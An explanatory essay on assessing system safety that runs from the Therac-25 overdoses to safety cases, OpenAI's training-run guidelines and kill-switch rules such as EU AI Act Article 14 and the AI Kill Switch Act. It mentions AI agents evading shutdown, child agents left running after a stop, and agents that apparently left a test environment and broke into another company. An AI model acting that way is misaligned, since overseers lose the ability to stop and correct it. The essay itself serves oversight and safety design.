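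A machine can be unsafe even when each of its parts has been approved, because the danger may lie in how the parts work together. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. The standard account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

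The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which converted the beam before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient would receive a huge dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines.

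At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the software failed in this way:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the machine began setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She moved the cursor back and changed the entry to "e" for electrons before the eight seconds were up.
3. One part of the program acted on the correction and another missed it.
4. The machine fired the strong beam with no target in place.

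The display showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator could continue by pressing a single key. Slow typing never triggered the fault, so an experienced operator was more likely to cause an overdose than a tester working carefully through a checklist.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses kept blowing whenever new students started using it. After the news from Tyler, a physicist at the centre found that he could blow the fuses with the same kind of quick correction. The hardware had been preventing overdoses, but users had treated the blown fuses as a nuisance. Years of safe operation had therefore shown only that the software was safe when used with the hardware interlocks.

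Before anyone removes a barrier, the assessor should ask how often it has acted and why. A barrier that has never acted may be unnecessary or may guard against a rare event, while one that acts every week is masking a recurring fault.

AECL's numbers would have misled an assessor. Its 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, on the assumption that testing had removed programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch arrangement and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but the overdoses continued.

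A second software fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. Every 256th pass, the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. A tester who tried random moments would have needed 766 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of encountering a skipped check. AECL's final corrections included independent hardware protection, which works even if some of these software faults remain undiscovered.

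### When to judge again

The Idaho fire panel also had approvals, but it became dangerous when installers fitted a different charger. An approval covers a part only in the arrangement tested. Ten parts have 45 possible pairings, and adding another part creates ten more that its own certificate doesn't cover.

The assessor should reassess the design after any change to the equipment, software, wiring, suppliers, staff or use of the system, but doesn't always have to start again. For example, if a company gives its purchasing agent a new tool, the route list, the attempts to bypass the gate and the drill need to be redone, but the calculations for an unaffected backup power supply can be kept. The designer should have to explain why each piece of old evidence still applies.

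A new model can invalidate evidence even when the surrounding software stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. Tests on short tasks had given little information about an agent that keeps trying for hours. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole action sequences before restoring limited access.

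### Arguing that a system is safe

Eight separate documents do not explain why a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. For the purchasing agent, the main claim could be that no new purchase can take place under its authority more than five minutes after a stop. Four smaller claims would support it:

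| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Money can leave only through the payment gate | Route list, bank statements compared with the gate's log |
| The gate refuses withdrawn authority | Tests, including after a restart |
| The refusal takes effect within five minutes | Timed drill |
| The agent cannot disable the gate | Dependency table |

The main claim is supported only if all four of these claims are true. If each is 95 per cent likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent. If the accounting program also pays any invoice that the agent saves in a shared folder, the first claim is false and the argument fails, however good the tests of the gate are. Writing the claims down makes this kind of error easier to find. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists testing a developer's own reasoning as a benefit of safety cases. It describes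 a safety case as an assessment of one system, and a company's safety framework as a policy for the whole organization.

A safety case can also become a formality, so an assessor should first read the hazards it leaves open. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left about 40 per cent of its hazards open, and that its preparation suffered from a general belief that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

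### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a run trains one of the most capable models by rewarding it for good results on tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

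Several of the guidelines match items on the assessor's list. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could access during training, such as an internet cache. They should also keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that any one of several senior managers should be able to veto a run. It also reports the guideline closest to a search for hidden routes, which is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or in grading other models, so that they can remove its effects.

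The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A safer rule would pause the run at the alert and require a person to decide to resume it.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning runs, not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, including deployment. It also says the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, which is the right thing to evaluate. But these are a company's statements about its own work, and outsiders need the underlying evidence to judge them.

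In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He argues that they should also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a barrier blocks it. The Chicago case supports this, since the blown fuses there had blocked overdoses that nobody investigated.

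Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors under pressure to approve will fall back on unprincipled judgements. Approval could then become a formality that stops nothing. The Nimrod shows that this risk is real. His argument is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model will never cause harm. A claim that no payment can leave an account five minutes after a stop is much narrower, and a drill can prove it false.

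### Official guidance

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organizations have mechanisms for overriding or deactivating an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people assigned to use them. An organization can meet this recommendation with a working stop mechanism and a named person, without showing that nothing acts after the stop.

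The University of California, Berkeley, has extended the framework to AI agents in a profile that adds automatic shutdown at set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against an agent that tries to evade either. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that the profile treats shutdown as ending a single program, which leaves any child agents running. The article also promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls without test results, but the objection is consistent with Zhu and Wang's experiments.

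In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published principles for using AI in control systems at industrial plants. They advise operators to keep people overseeing the AI and to include it in incident response plans. These are sensible preparations for a failure, but an operator can have an incident plan without having traced or tested the routes the plan would need to close.

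### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

Under the article's "safe state" wording, a stop button alone is not enough, because a provider must also consider what condition the system is in after it stops. But the article does not define that state or require proof that queued jobs can no longer run and copied credentials can no longer be used. An assessor could reasonably argue that a system whose orders still go out has not reached a safe state, though the wording does not compel that reading.

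Other parts of the Act help a little by requiring providers to manage foreseeable risks and test the system. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. But a charger swap like the one in Idaho might not count as substantial.

These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An agent that buys office supplies would probably not be high-risk.

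### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. A draft dated ten days earlier, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The draft applies only if the company also offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

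Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as interference with a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would not have its own switch. An appeal would not suspend the order.

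The draft requires companies to have a shutdown switch, but not to prove that hidden routes are closed. All four abilities concern the model and its users, and none mentions work that the model has already handed to other programs. Officials must verify compliance by audit, inspection or other review, but only after a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order. The draft does not require a drill before then, so a company might not fully test its switch until a real emergency.

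The penalties have weaknesses too. A company would face up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company earning $20 billion a year from its system takes in about $55 million a day, so defying the order could cost it less than obeying, although the Attorney General could also take it to court. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This lets a company test its switch without fear of a fine, but the 30 days may never start for a company that never tests, because it may never discover the defect.

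It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the July breach at Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the breach as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses. But a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the breach is still covered, because the draft limits red-teaming to controlled environments and the agents had left theirs when they broke into another company. An assessor should not have to depend on that argument, because an agent under test can leave behind the same jobs and credentials as one in public use.

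Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the proposals before Congress but found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.
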